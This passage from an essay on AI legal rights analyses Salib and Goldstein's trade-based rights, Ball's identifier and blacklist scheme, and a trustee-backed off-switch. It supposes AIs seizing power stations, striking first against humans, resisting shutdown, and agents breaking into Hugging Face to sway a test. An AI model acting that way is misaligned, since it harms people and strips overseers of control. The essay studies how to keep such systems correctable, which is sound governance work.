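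Whether an AI would trade peacefully with humans would depend partly on whether it still needed human work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires Betty, an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for the same reason, if its scarcest resource was chips and human workers did not use any. If electricity was scarcest, humans would compete with the AI for it, and the AI might gain more by seizing the power stations than by trading.

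Timing is a more serious problem, because peace in the model requires that neither side can foresee a last trade. An AI that expected to be able to defeat humans safely in five years could trade honestly until then and attack afterwards. Humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. But a limit on copying would be very hard to verify.

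The three rights therefore make most sense for an AI that expects to exist for years and to keep needing human goods. They would have done little to restrain the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because those agents were trying to influence a test result within hours and had no long trading relationship to lose.

### Identifying agents and excluding the criminal ones

Dean Ball makes a similar argument in his Hyperdimensional essay on self-sustaining agents, warning that a total ban would push them into crime. He instead proposes permanent identifiers, with a blacklist only for criminal agents, so that the rest could earn a lawful income that they would risk losing if they broke the law.

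The blacklist deters an agent when *qL* > *g*, where *q* is the chance that the authorities catch it, *L* is the lawful income it would lose, and *g* is the gain from the crime. Under a total ban, *L* is zero, so exclusion does not deter anything. Salib and Goldstein find the same problem in threatening an AI that already expects deletion.

A ban might still reduce the number of self-sustaining agents, because some would never earn enough from crime to pay for their computing, but those that survived would be the ones more successful at crime. A ban looks better than Ball's approach if cutting off lawful income would prevent most such agents from appearing, and worse if they will exist whatever governments do.

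His scheme would also need to make it hard for a blacklisted agent to start again under another name. If a new identifier cost a few dollars, that is all the agent would lose. Governments could require a large deposit, or a long record of honest dealing before an agent could make valuable contracts. They would have to decide whether to blacklist only the offending copy or every copy of the same model. Blacklisting them all would give the copies a reason to report one another, but would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

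An identifier can identify an AI agent without making it a legal person, just as a registration number does for a ship. Idaho or Tennessee could therefore adopt Ball's scheme without repealing their statutes. Agents would still need a company or a human to sign enforceable contracts for them.

### Rights with an off-switch

Legal rights need not put an AI beyond human control, although a right to sue anyone who destroyed it might seem to do so. Rights to property and contract can coexist with an off-switch, as long as shutting the AI down does not also wipe out everything it has earned.

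A trustee could hold some of an AI's earnings and spend them on its lawful goals after a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If humans switched it off, the trustee could pay for other computers to continue the search. The money would come from the AI's own trade, so humans would have less reason to break a promise to continue the search than if they had to pay for it themselves.

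The trustee would have to offer the AI enough, but not too much. Let *K* be the value to the AI of what the trustee would do, *R* the value it expects from resisting shutdown, and *V* the value it expects from continuing to run. The AI has a reason to accept shutdown if *K* > *R*. But if *K* > *V*, it would prefer to be switched off and might misbehave to bring that about. The arrangement therefore needs *R* < *K* < *V*. Because resisting is risky, the gap between *R* and *V* may be fairly wide, but it would narrow as the AI became more likely to resist successfully. An AI that valued its own survival above everything else might refuse shutdown whatever the trustee offered.

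Someone would also have to control the switch. If the developer controlled it, the developer could shut the AI down whenever a better model came along, and the AI would again have a reason to strike first. A court could instead approve ordinary shutdowns in advance. In an emergency, officials could stop the AI immediately and a judge could review the decision afterwards, with the AI's weights stored in case the judge ordered a restart.

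Accepting an off-switch in return for a bank account and access to the courts would suit an AI without territory better than one that claimed to be a state. A company is a legal person even though a court can dissolve it, so an off-switch is compatible with legal personality in domestic law. But a state has to be independent, and a government that foreign officials could lawfully switch off would struggle to meet that requirement. An AI that accepted the switch would therefore give up much of its case for statehood.
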